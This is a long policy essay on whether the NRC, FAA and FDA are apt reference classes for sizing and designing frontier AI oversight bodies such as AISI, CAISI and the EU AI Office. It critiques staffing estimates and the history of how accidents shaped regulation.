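# Whether mature hazardous-industry regulators are an apt reference class for frontier AI

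## What is being compared, and what is the comparison for?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since late 2023, several governments have set up small public institutes to test these models, and the European Union now has an office that enforces rules on them. People who doubt that these bodies can do their job often compare them with the agencies that oversee nuclear power, aviation and medicines, which have thousands of staff and can keep a product off the market. Others think the comparison is misleading because AI is too unlike reactors, aircraft and drugs.

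The older agencies are mature regulators, with decades of practice, settled legal powers and established technical standards. Three American agencies come up most often.

### The agencies on each side

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) oversees civilian reactors, nuclear materials and radioactive waste. Nobody may build or run a commercial reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. The agency's budget request for fiscal year 2025 provided for the equivalent of about 2,900 full-time staff.

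The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, airlines and pilots, and runs air traffic control. It employs about 45,000 people and can ground a whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, vaccines, medical devices and most food. A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has approved it. The agency had roughly 19,000 staff before March 2025, when its parent department announced a cut of about 3,500.

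These counts are a year or more old, and federal job cuts have probably made some of them too high. An error of a fifth would hardly affect the comparison, because the AI bodies are at most a tenth the size.

The best funded of the AI testing bodies is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside a government department. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. HM Treasury, in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), promised it a further £120 million in October. AISI tests leading models before their release, but it depends on the companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to compel a company to share a model. They also report that in September 2026 the White House asked the American companies to withhold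 new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

AISI can advise. In late November, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. The Prime Minister read the passage aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). So a body of this size can reach the head of government, which is real influence but far short of the power to ground a fleet.

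Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. If an employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people. According to the same report, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House.

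CAISI still produces tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one that CAISI developed with Scale AI, consisting of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Such findings are useful, but they do not by themselves stop a release. The US government's framework for reviewing models is formally voluntary, though the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it voluntary "in name only". CAISI also lacks a secure legal basis of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and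 authorise its funding.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, looks more like a regulator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and companies can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

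Its staff numbers are less certain. The European Commission's undated web page *European AI Office* gives more than 125 people across six units, several of which promote AI rather than regulate it. A Commission vice-president later told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the unit at 36. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), another Associated Press report, says the office is adding 38 people to monitor companies. These may be largely the same people as those already counted in the safety unit, or recruits to other units, because a New York Times count from late September, relayed by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, still had only about 40 in the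 safety unit. For staff working on the most capable models, 40 is the figure to use.

### Who makes the comparison

In June 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, proposed an independent AI agency like the NRC. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he argues that nobody responded to electricity or nuclear technology by refusing to use it. Instead the country has a commission for energy, another for nuclear power and the FAA for aviation, and he thinks AI should have an agency too, one "stronger than the innovation and safety division of commerce", meaning CAISI. His argument rests only on the premise that a technology this important should come under public rules, so it doesn't depend on AI physically resembling a reactor.

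Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations under President Obama, made a more detailed proposal in September in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026). Sunstein observes that the United States has an NRC, an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, concludes that it needs an AI commission now, and offers sixteen tentative notes on its design. The commission would have powers to investigate, require disclosures, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. On licensing, which requires an authority's approval before an activity can go ahead, Sunstein says only that the commission might have the power and that this "is not clear". The proposal therefore doesn't assume that an agency like the NRC must license as the NRC does. Sunstein uses the NRC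 mainly to illustrate one way of leading an agency, with several members and a chair rather than a single head like the EPA's.

The *AI Safety* page of Elijah Manley's campaign also draws on aviation. It says that Anthropic argued in June 2026 for a government power to block or reverse the release of any model that fails independent safety testing, and likens this to the FAA. It is unclear whether Anthropic drew the parallel or the campaign added it. By contrast, an opinion article from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, another California Democrat, argues that AI needs a referee instead of a regulator. CAISI would decide what counts as the industry's best practice, companies that met that standard would gain protection from liability under state law, and the standard would rise as practice improved. The article says this would suit a fast-moving technology better than a fixed safety standard.

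Khanna, Sunstein and Liccardo are all arguing about what kind of institution to build. None of their arguments depends on how many people AISI employs, although many readers will take any mention of the NRC as a point about the staffing gap between the two.

### Reference classes and analogies

A reference class is the set of past or existing cases against which someone judges a new one. An insurer can estimate the chance that a man of fifty will live to sixty-one from the share of fifty-year-old men who did. But if the man also has tuberculosis and has moved to a warmer country for his health, each of these facts puts him in a different group with a different survival rate. John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and philosophers call it the reference class problem.

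Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that versions of the problem arise for the other leading theories of probability, as well as for the theory that defines probability as a frequency. Hájek separates two questions. The first is whether the man has a single true probability of surviving. Hájek answers it by treating probabilities as conditional from the start, so that there is one probability given the man's age, another given his age and illness, and no need for a further one that belongs to him alone. This leaves unanswered the second question, which of these probabilities should guide a decision.

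Frontier AI fits several reference classes. It is a hazardous technology, a kind of software, an industry with few leading firms, an asset that governments compete over, and a field whose public oversight bodies are about three years old. Nuclear power is also hazardous, but it is not software. Most software reached the market without any agency's approval, so someone who starts from software will expect far lighter oversight than someone who starts from reactors, and neither has made a factual mistake. Scoring industries feature by feature makes the choice of reference class easier to inspect, but someone still has to pick the features.

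Often there are too few cases for frequencies to mean much, so people reason from one case to another by analogy. Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) supplies the standard vocabulary, which can be illustrated by comparing gas molecules to billiard balls. Both move and collide, and these known similarities are the positive analogy. Colour, which billiard balls have and molecules lack, is part of the negative analogy. The neutral analogy covers the properties of billiard balls that we don't yet know whether molecules share. This part makes the comparison useful because it suggests what to look for next.

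The NRC and a future AI agency would both oversee technology that could severely harm people who never bought it, and companies that know more about that technology than officials do. These similarities are part of the positive analogy. The negative analogy includes the NRC's settled licensing system, which a new AI agency would lack. We don't yet know whether AI oversight will grow as nuclear oversight did, so that question is part of the neutral analogy.

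Counting similarities against differences is not enough to tell whether such an argument works. Hesse also required that the properties within each case be causally related, and that no known difference involve the causally important properties. Colour does not affect how billiard balls bounce, so they can still serve as a model for colourless molecules, but the model would fail if molecules passed through one another. A difference is a relevant disanalogy when it weakens the conclusion in this way, so which differences matter depends on the conclusion.

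### Three uses and one test

One use of the comparison is to measure a shortfall in oversight capacity, meaning the staff, money, expertise, access and legal powers that a public body can use to regulate an industry. The mature regulator serves as a benchmark, so it needs to have done similar work, and the count has to cover only the people who do that work. For example, the FAA has 45,000 employees and AISI has 100 technical staff, a ratio of 450 to 1. But around 35,000 of the FAA's employees work in the organisation that runs air traffic, and more than 7,000 work in the part that certifies and inspects. Counting only the second group lowers the ratio to about 70 to 1, and including AISI's non-technical staff would lower it further.

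An AI body can also be measured against a peer or against the work it has to do. The Associated Press compared CAISI with AISI, which shows a gap between two small bodies but not whether the larger one is adequate. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that the AI Office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. An estimate like that can be based on the work to be done, without reference to a mature regulator, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the list of tasks.

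The comparison also guides the design of institutions, as it does for Khanna and Sunstein, since a designer can borrow parts of an existing regulator. The AI Now Institute's *I. Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, which takes the FDA as a model, shows that the first step is to decide what the agency's authority covers. Its discussions with experts raised options including sorting systems by risk, regulating a product once a company commercialises it, and setting separate duties for each firm along the supply chain. A designer may learn more from one well-understood agency than from the headcounts of a dozen, provided that the borrowed part works for reasons that also hold for AI.

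Prediction is the most demanding of the three. Someone who says that AI testing bodies will grow into something like the FAA is treating mature regulators as a sample of what happens to new oversight bodies, so Hájek's problem applies directly. The sample is also skewed, because it excludes agencies that were shut down early. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technologies and stopped funding it in 1995. The office was closer in function to AISI than the NRC is, but a forecast based only on the NRC, FAA and FDA leaves it out.

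For all of these uses, a difference between frontier AI and an older industry matters only if it changes the conclusion someone is drawing. One can test this by writing down the conclusion and asking whether it would change if the difference did not exist.

Sunstein's proposal shows why the purpose of the comparison matters. Congress created the NRC as an independent agency, whose commissioners the president could remove only for cause. The Supreme Court has since turned against such agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve and possibly a few others, and Sunstein thinks it unlikely that Congress could now create an independent AI commission. An AI regulator modeled on the NRC would therefore lack one of its main features. Sunstein's substitute is a public promise by the president to respect the members' tenure, which no court could enforce. But this legal obstacle doesn't affect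 the measurement of a shortfall. If evaluating a new model properly takes 200 people and the government employs 40, it is 160 short.

The headcount would still be 160 short even if staff under political control achieve less. A critic could object that they may achieve less, and the fact that CAISI has stopped publishing lends this some support. But the objection is about how a government uses its capacity, and it would need separate evidence.

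## Which industries resemble frontier AI when their features are measured?

Most people who compare frontier AI with an older industry start from a hunch that the two are alike. In 2024 and 2025, a few researchers tried to make the comparison systematically. Some scored government agencies, some scored the industries themselves, and others collected the literature on one comparison to see how people had used it.

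### Scoring the federal agencies

In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (2024), Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, searched the whole US federal government for agencies that an AI regulator could learn from. They thought earlier researchers had picked case studies by intuition and so had probably missed useful ones. They chose traits that seemed important in an AI regulator, chose a numerical proxy for each, and ranked the agencies. Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise.

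Five traits made it into the final ranking:

- **Intensiveness** is how much an agency restricts the companies it oversees. The proxy is the number of times words such as "shall" and "must" appear in its part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules.
- **Expertise** is the share of the agency's staff who have a doctorate.
- **Enforcement against powerful companies** uses fines since 2000 on members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It combines the total value of the fines, the number above $30 million, and the number above 0.1% of the company's market value.
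- **Risk assessment** is a count, in the same Code, of 23 terms and their variants, such as "risk analysis" and "risk-based".
- **Uncertainty assessment** is a similar count of 24 terms, such as "sensitivity analysis" and "fault tree".

On each trait, the highest agency got 1, the lowest got 0, and the others got proportional scores in between. Each agency's average covers only the traits for which it had data. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had the highest average. When the averages are scaled so that the EPA's is 1, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank that also supervises large banks, ranks second among all agencies at 0.54. Recalculating from the published data reproduces the Fed's 0.54 and gives the other scores below. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices the stock and bond markets.

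| Agency | Restrictions | Staff with doctorates | Fines on S&P 500 companies | Risk terms | Uncertainty terms | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPA | 4.82 million | 12.8% | $36.8bn | 409 | 94 | 1.00 |
| Fed | 0.40 million | 19.2% | $3.9bn | 1,165 | 11 | 0.54 |
| SEC | 0.58 million | 3.0% | $22.0bn | 217 | 33 | 0.50 |
| NRC | 0.60 million | 8.2% | $0.06bn | 392 | 14 | 0.24 |
| FDA | 0.95 million | no data | $10.4bn | 116 | 0 | 0.18 |
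| FAA | 0.92 million | no data | $0.46bn | 63 | 14 | 0.16 |

Six financial regulators ranked above the NRC, FDA and FAA, but those three were still in the top 5% of federal agencies, the paper's cut-off for a case worth studying. The average agency scored only 0.03.

The five numbers describe institutions, not AI or any other technology. The Fed scored high because it has traits the authors wanted in an AI regulator, not because banking resembles frontier AI. The authors offered the ranking only as a list of places to look for ideas about institutional design. It can't show how many staff an AI body needs or what such a body will grow into.

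### What counting words can and cannot show

The Fed's second place depends on two doubtful measures. Three banking rules supply 908 of its 1,165 risk-assessment terms, and the largest contributor sets out how much capital banks must hold. Such rules constantly refer to "risk-weighted assets", a standard banking phrase that matches the search term "risk-weighted". The count probably reflects that phrase more than how much risk assessment the Fed does. The doctorate measure is also doubtful, because the Fed also sets interest rates and employs many economists for that work. Without these two traits, the Fed drops to 0.13, roughly level with the FDA and FAA at 0.14. The SEC stays at 0.53 because of its fines.

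Missing data also affects the scores. The paper has no figure for the share of FDA staff with doctorates, but the share at the FDA's parent department is 21%. If the FDA had the same share, its score would rise from 0.18 to 0.30, above the NRC's.

Fines are a poor measure of enforcement by agencies that have stronger tools. Anderson-Samways and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. The FAA's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX would add nothing to an enforcement score based on fines.

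The study also included interviews with five experts on federal regulation, which support the EPA's first place much better than the Fed's. Interviewees named the EPA for every trait and the FDA for almost as many, and one called the EPA "just the best at risk regulation, period." No individual financial regulator came up for more than one trait. Two interviewees said the FDA handles uncertainty well, although its rules contain none of the 24 uncertainty terms. Three of the five warned that the wording of regulations may not reflect what an agency does day to day.

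A word count can show which obligations an agency has written down, and so where a researcher might start reading. The researcher would have to study the agency itself to find out whether officials carry out those obligations, or whether doing so makes anyone safer.

As a check on the search terms, outside experts judged whether each one captured the trait. Agreement was 0.86 for the risk-assessment terms and 0.38 for the uncertainty terms, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This check can't detect the banking problem, because experts may well agree that "risk-weighted" sounds like risk assessment, and the phrase can still mislead when a capital rule repeats it hundreds of times.

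A sixth trait, attention to tail risks (very unlikely events that would do enormous harm), was dropped because the agreement was −0.02, no better than chance. The search terms for it included "black swan" and "catastrophic risk". The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation came first with 136 hits because "catastrophic risk protection" is a kind of insurance for farmers. The EPA's only three hits came from a rule about its employees' claims for personal property, and the NRC had none.

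Discarding these results was right, but the loss is serious for anyone interested in the NRC, because the ranking now leaves out the possibility of catastrophe, which is a large part of why people compare AI with nuclear power. The interviews don't fill the gap. Two experts thought no federal agency explicitly tries to deal with tail risks, while others named the EPA, the NRC or the Department of Homeland Security.

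Later papers have mostly gone back to choosing cases by argument, and they disagree about nuclear power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which is about companies' use of their own models before release, sets aside nuclear power and aviation because harm from testing a reactor or an aircraft usually stays more local than harm from a toxic chemical that gets into the air and water. It prefers dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides. The EPA oversees the last two, so this argument leads to the same agency that came first in the count. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, because of the potential for catastrophe and the need to settle before an accident who will pay for it.

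Both papers could be right. How far harm spreads matters for deciding what to control before release, and the size of the worst case matters for deciding how much insurance a company should carry. But the choice of feature then largely determines which industry frontier AI appears to resemble.

### How critical is an AI audit?

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) scored AI as well as the older industries. They asked whether governments or private firms should audit AI developers, and how many staff a public auditor would need. They compared nine existing auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical devices, company accounts, credit ratings of securities, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on the power grid and at defence contractors. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms. The nuclear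 case covers protecting plants from attack and leaves out the safety of reactor designs, which is what most people have in mind when they mention the NRC.

Their main concept is criticality, which combines four features of an industry and its audits:

- how much harm an accident could do to outsiders, which they took from Britain's National Risk Register;
- how uncertain the risks are, which they judged from the length of the international technical standards and the share still in draft;
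- how costly it is to check a company's claims, which they judged from how invasive the tests are;
- how sensitive the information is, which they judged from the government's restrictions on it.

Each feature was rated low, medium or high. Where criticality was high and a few firms dominated the market, public officials tended to do more of the auditing. In aviation, officials help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors do most of the work and the government checks the auditors.

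The pattern comes from nine cases, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't measure whether any of the regimes worked. It assumes that an arrangement works when it suits its industry. If officials do the auditing in aviation for some historical reason, the pattern is a weak guide to who should audit AI.

AI's ratings are ranges instead of single values. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, its four ratings average between 1.5 and 3.0. By the same calculation, accounting and securities score 1.5, and aviation and nuclear cybersecurity score 2.5. So on these measurements, frontier AI could be no more critical than accounting, or more critical than anything else in the sample.

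Two ratings, harm to outsiders and sensitivity of information, account for two-thirds of the width of this range because the paper allows each to be either low or high. The other two ratings range only from medium to high. The paper rated sensitivity low for the time being because governments then placed few restrictions on what AI auditors could share. That low rating is probably out of date, given that the White House asked American companies in September to withhold new models from AISI. If sensitivity is now high, the bottom of the range rises to 2.0, level with cybersecurity on the power grid. The rating for harm to outsiders remains open, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will disagree about it too.

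### How 40 staff became more than 1,000

Stein and colleagues then estimated how many full-time equivalent staff (FTE) a public auditor of AI would need. For each regime, they divided the number of auditing officials by the size of the US market in billions of dollars, then multiplied by 25 because they put the US generative AI industry at $25 billion in 2024.

| Regime | Auditing staff | US market used | Staff per $bn | Times 25 | Range they gave |
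| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 36 | $0.36bn | 66.7 | 1,667 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | $63bn | 28.9 | 723 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 11 | $0.81bn | 13.6 | 340 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | $185bn | 6.5 | 163 | 100–200 |
| Securities | 30 | $161bn | 0.19 | 5 | under 30 |

Accounting and radio devices also came out at under 30.

The nuclear row looks the most alarming but is the least reliable. Its $0.36 billion is an estimate of what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, not the nuclear industry's revenue. AI's $25 billion is about 69 times as large, so scaling up the 36 nuclear staff (rounded to 40 in the paper's main table) gives more than a thousand.

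The arithmetic is also wrong, because dividing 36 staff by $0.36 billion gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not the printed 66.7, which would be correct for 24 staff. A ratio of 100 would mean 2,500 staff for AI.

The row would still be flawed if the division were corrected, because its two market figures measure different things. The $25 billion is sales of AI, so the comparable figure for nuclear power would be sales of electricity. American reactors generate around 775 terawatt-hours a year, worth roughly $30 billion at $40 per megawatt-hour. On that basis, 36 officials scale to about 30 for AI.

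The staff count is also flawed, because only 12 of the 36 staff work on the cybersecurity programme. Another 12 handle rules on whether plant workers are fit for duty, and the last 12 run mock attacks on the plants. Counting all 2,900 NRC staff instead would give about 2,400 for AI. The estimate from this one industry can therefore be almost anything from 30 to 2,400, depending on which staff and spending are counted. The power-grid row has the same problem, since it also divides by cybersecurity spending.

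The aviation figure is better, but still imperfect. The 1,822 staff come from two parts of the FAA, and the count relies on guesses about how each divides its time. For example, a third of the 5,140 people in Flight Standards were assumed to work on certification, inspection and enforcement, and a fifth was then subtracted for enforcement. The $63 billion appears to be the market for commercial aircraft, but Flight Standards also inspects airlines and pilots, and American airlines take in well over $200 billion a year. Adding that revenue would lower the estimate for AI from 723 to below 200, close to the figure from medical devices.

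### Does an AI auditor need hundreds of staff?

The paper concludes that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI's criticality and market concentration stay high. This conclusion doesn't depend on the nuclear row, which can't support it. Medical devices and aviation together suggest between 150 and 700 staff, with the lower half of that range more likely once airlines are included. If AI turned out to be only as critical as securities or accounting, the same method would give fewer than 30.

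Scaling staff by revenue is also flawed because, as the authors partly concede, an industry's size needn't match the amount of auditing it requires. If AI sales reached $100 billion, aviation's rate would imply 2,900 staff, even if companies released no more models than before. An aircraft inspector's work grows with the number of aircraft, but a model needs roughly the same tests whether a thousand or a billion people use it.

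Estimating from the work itself avoids this problem. Stein and colleagues also asked 11 people with experience of AI auditing, from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits, to estimate the effort needed to audit one new model or major update. Four kinds of test dominate their estimates. Specialists in fields such as biology try to get the model to behave dangerously, and engineers give it extra tools to see the most it can do. The other two kinds study how people use the model and how it affects society. If the risks proved serious, each kind of test would take an estimated 10 to 100 people working for a month.

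Adding the smaller tasks brings the total to between 55 and 460 person-months per model. Ten models a year would need between 45 and 380 staff if the work were spread evenly. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, because every test would have to need the least or the most work estimated for it. Assuming about 30 people for each of the four tests gives roughly 130 staff. The number would be higher if launches fell close together.

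A small group made these guesses in early 2024, and both the models and the tools for testing them have changed a great deal since. Still, they are in the right units, and they start from a list of tasks, so a critic can dispute one item without rejecting the whole estimate. They are also roughly similar to the figures in the better rows of the staffing table.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports a more recent proposal, with a figure of similar size, to give the European AI Office's safety unit 100 FTE and the whole team implementing the EU's AI Act 200. The safety unit has about 40 people. AISI already has more than 100 technical staff, though many of them do research as well as testing. The best available estimates therefore suggest that, for evaluating models, the AI Office needs perhaps two or three times as many staff as it has. That shortfall is real, but far smaller than the one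 found by comparing an AI body with the whole FAA.

"Hundreds" of staff is therefore a fair order of magnitude for a body that tests the leading models itself, if it means the low hundreds. The estimate covers only auditing, so a regulator that also wrote rules, investigated incidents and took companies to court would need more people. These studies don't include an estimate of how many.

### Does an analogy need close similarity?

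How closely an industry's features match those of frontier AI may not matter, because a comparison can help even when the two things are very different. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends the nuclear comparison on these grounds after reviewing 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and recommend something for AI, and excluded those that only discuss whether the analogy is good. The sample therefore leans towards people who found the comparison worth using, so it can show what they used it for but not how often it misleads people.

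Most of the review concerns weapons and international politics, including the years around the first atomic bomb, rivalry between great powers, and bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The review discusses the NRC only under domestic safety regulation, where Hatz cites seven works, among them the paper by Stein and colleagues.

Hatz finds that writers use the nuclear case in three ways that don't require it to match AI closely. They borrow concepts from it, as Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did when they turned mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that rival states might refrain from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's systems. They draw warnings from it, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control.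 They also use it to widen the range of proposals that people will take seriously, since governments in the 1940s discussed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

The argument is convincing for borrowing concepts and for imagining proposals. A borrowed concept can be useful even if the writer then explains why it doesn't quite fit, and a proposal can be worth discussing wherever it came from.

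A historical case has to resemble AI more closely than Hatz allows if it is to serve as a warning. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because the plan would have locked in America's lead. That rejection is a warning about AI only if today's rivals would object to a similar plan for a similar reason. Nuclear technology and AI can differ in other ways, but the cause of the failure has to be present in both cases, which is the condition Mary Hesse set for any argument by analogy.

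Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. For instance, many writers have concluded that a copy of the IAEA would struggle because software is harder to monitor than uranium. This conclusion is useful, and it depends on the differences between nuclear technology and AI, but it supports the critics, who said the policy wouldn't transfer.

This defence covers only part of one of the three uses of the comparison with mature regulators. It doesn't support using the comparison to measure a shortfall. Someone who says an AI body needs 700 staff because of how the FAA staffs its inspections is relying on the two jobs being alike, and if they aren't, the number is wrong. The defence doesn't support prediction either. Hatz relays other scholars' warnings that nuclear history is a single case and that nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened.

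For design, the defence covers the early stage, when people are listing options and naming problems, but it doesn't extend to copying a rule. One proposal in Hatz's review would make AI developers show, before going ahead, that certain risks are below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. This would work only if someone can estimate an AI model's risks well enough, which is again a question of how similar AI is to nuclear power.

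An industry has to resemble frontier AI only in the respects that matter for the practice being copied, and two papers borrow from several fields on that basis. *Beyond Training* (2026) chooses a different precedent for each task. It accepts arms control as a guide for controlling the hardware that trains models, because both involve a small number of large facilities. For monitoring models in use, it draws on bank transaction monitoring, the tracking of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and aviation safety reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) borrows independent review from clinical research and compulsory incident reporting from aviation. It acknowledges that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. That disagreement is a serious obstacle to certifying a model as the FAA certifies an aircraft design, but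 a much smaller one to incident reporting, which needs companies that notice when something has gone wrong and an authority that passes the lesson on.

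## Did accidents build the mature regulators, and are those agencies the right size?

Anyone who estimates an AI body's staffing from the FAA's or the NRC's assumes that those agencies are about the right size for their work. A sceptic can reply that nobody ever calculated how many people the work required, and that mature regulators grew in bursts after disasters, so their size today reflects how alarmed politicians were at the time.

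Scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, according to Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event alarms the public and elected officials respond with a law. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. If the tragedy narrative is true of the FDA, FAA and NRC, AI testing bodies may be small only because AI hasn't had a disaster yet.

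Accidents were common in early aviation and medicine, so almost any law would have followed one. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that an accident caused a law. It is more useful to ask what officials were already planning and how the accident changed their plans.

### Medicines: the elixir and thalidomide

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company checked the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The product killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of such poisonings.

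The FDA was short of legal power more than of staff. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the agency sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and, with help from local officials, recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons of elixir that Massengill had distributed. But no law required a safety test, and the FDA could legally seize the product only because an "elixir" is supposed to contain alcohol and this one didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no case.

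A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. Cavers, who had helped draft it and admitted to being biased, wrote in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that there was seldom any doubt that some law would pass. By Cavers's account, the disaster could well have happened under the earlier versions of the bill too, although the FDA could have seized the drug more easily. After the deaths, Congress added a clause that required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. Cavers thought that a comprehensive licensing system had been politically out of reach in 1933, but in 1938 the Senate passed its version of the new-drug clause without debate.

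So the deaths did make a stronger power possible, but it is less clear whether they did so through public pressure. FDA's *Part II*, an official history, credits a public outcry with getting the bill through Congress. Cavers says newspapers barely covered the bill, apparently because they feared losing advertising revenue. Five months after it became law, consumer groups were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to it. People may have been outraged by the deaths without following the bill, in which case legislators needed less public pressure than the tragedy narrative suggests.

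Nor was any disaster enough. Dinitrophenol, a slimming drug, had already killed and blinded people, and Congress had left the 1906 law in place.

Thalidomide is a stranger case, because American regulation had largely worked. The sedative caused thousands of birth defects in Europe and Australia, but Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had delayed its approval under the 1938 law. About 20,000 Americans took it anyway, in trials that the companies ran mostly as marketing. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) recounts how Senator Estes Kefauver, whose campaign to regulate drug prices had stalled, used the scandal to win a unanimous vote in 1962. By then Congress had removed most of the provisions on price competition, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases.

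Before the 1962 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected. The law required the company to wait for FDA approval and to prove that the drug worked, even though the complaints about thalidomide were about its safety.

*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, a critique from January 2026, calls the testing rules of 1938 and 1962 "crisis-driven regulatory panic". Its best evidence is that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, so tests on them would have missed the danger. This is a fair criticism of relying on animal tests, but the requirement to prove that a drug works, which went beyond the accident that prompted it, had a separate justification. Cavers had pointed out in 1939 that a diabetic who takes a harmless plant extract instead of insulin will die as surely as if the extract were poison.

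### Aviation: the plan came first

Planning for the FAA began before the accident usually credited with its creation. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* reports that outside experts spent 1955 studying the country's future aviation needs for the White House. In February 1956 Eisenhower appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to draw up a plan. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The FAA's page on the accident, *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7*, calls it a major factor in the agency's creation.

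Curtis recommended an independent aviation agency in May 1957, and the administration hoped to send Congress a bill in January 1959. But in April and May 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed 61 people. Committee leaders in both houses introduced bills the day after the second collision. Eisenhower (1958) explained in *Special Message to the Congress* that the latest collision had made the need too urgent to wait for the next session. He signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August.

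Going by these dates, the 1958 collisions brought the bill forward by about seven months. Their real effect was probably larger, because a bill sent in January 1959 could have stalled as the drug bill had. *Air Law*, a law review note on the Act, argues that Congress saw the need for immediate action only after several tragedies.

The accidents explain much less about the agency's size. The new FAA took over an existing air traffic service, and most of its staff still work in air traffic, where staffing needs rise with the number of flights. Curtis expected take-offs and landings to grow from 65 million in 1956 to 115 million in 1975, and that much traffic would require many controllers even without recent collisions.

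### Nuclear power: new rules, few new staff

The NRC was four years old when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the accident was the most serious in the history of American commercial nuclear power, but the radiation released had no detectable health effects.

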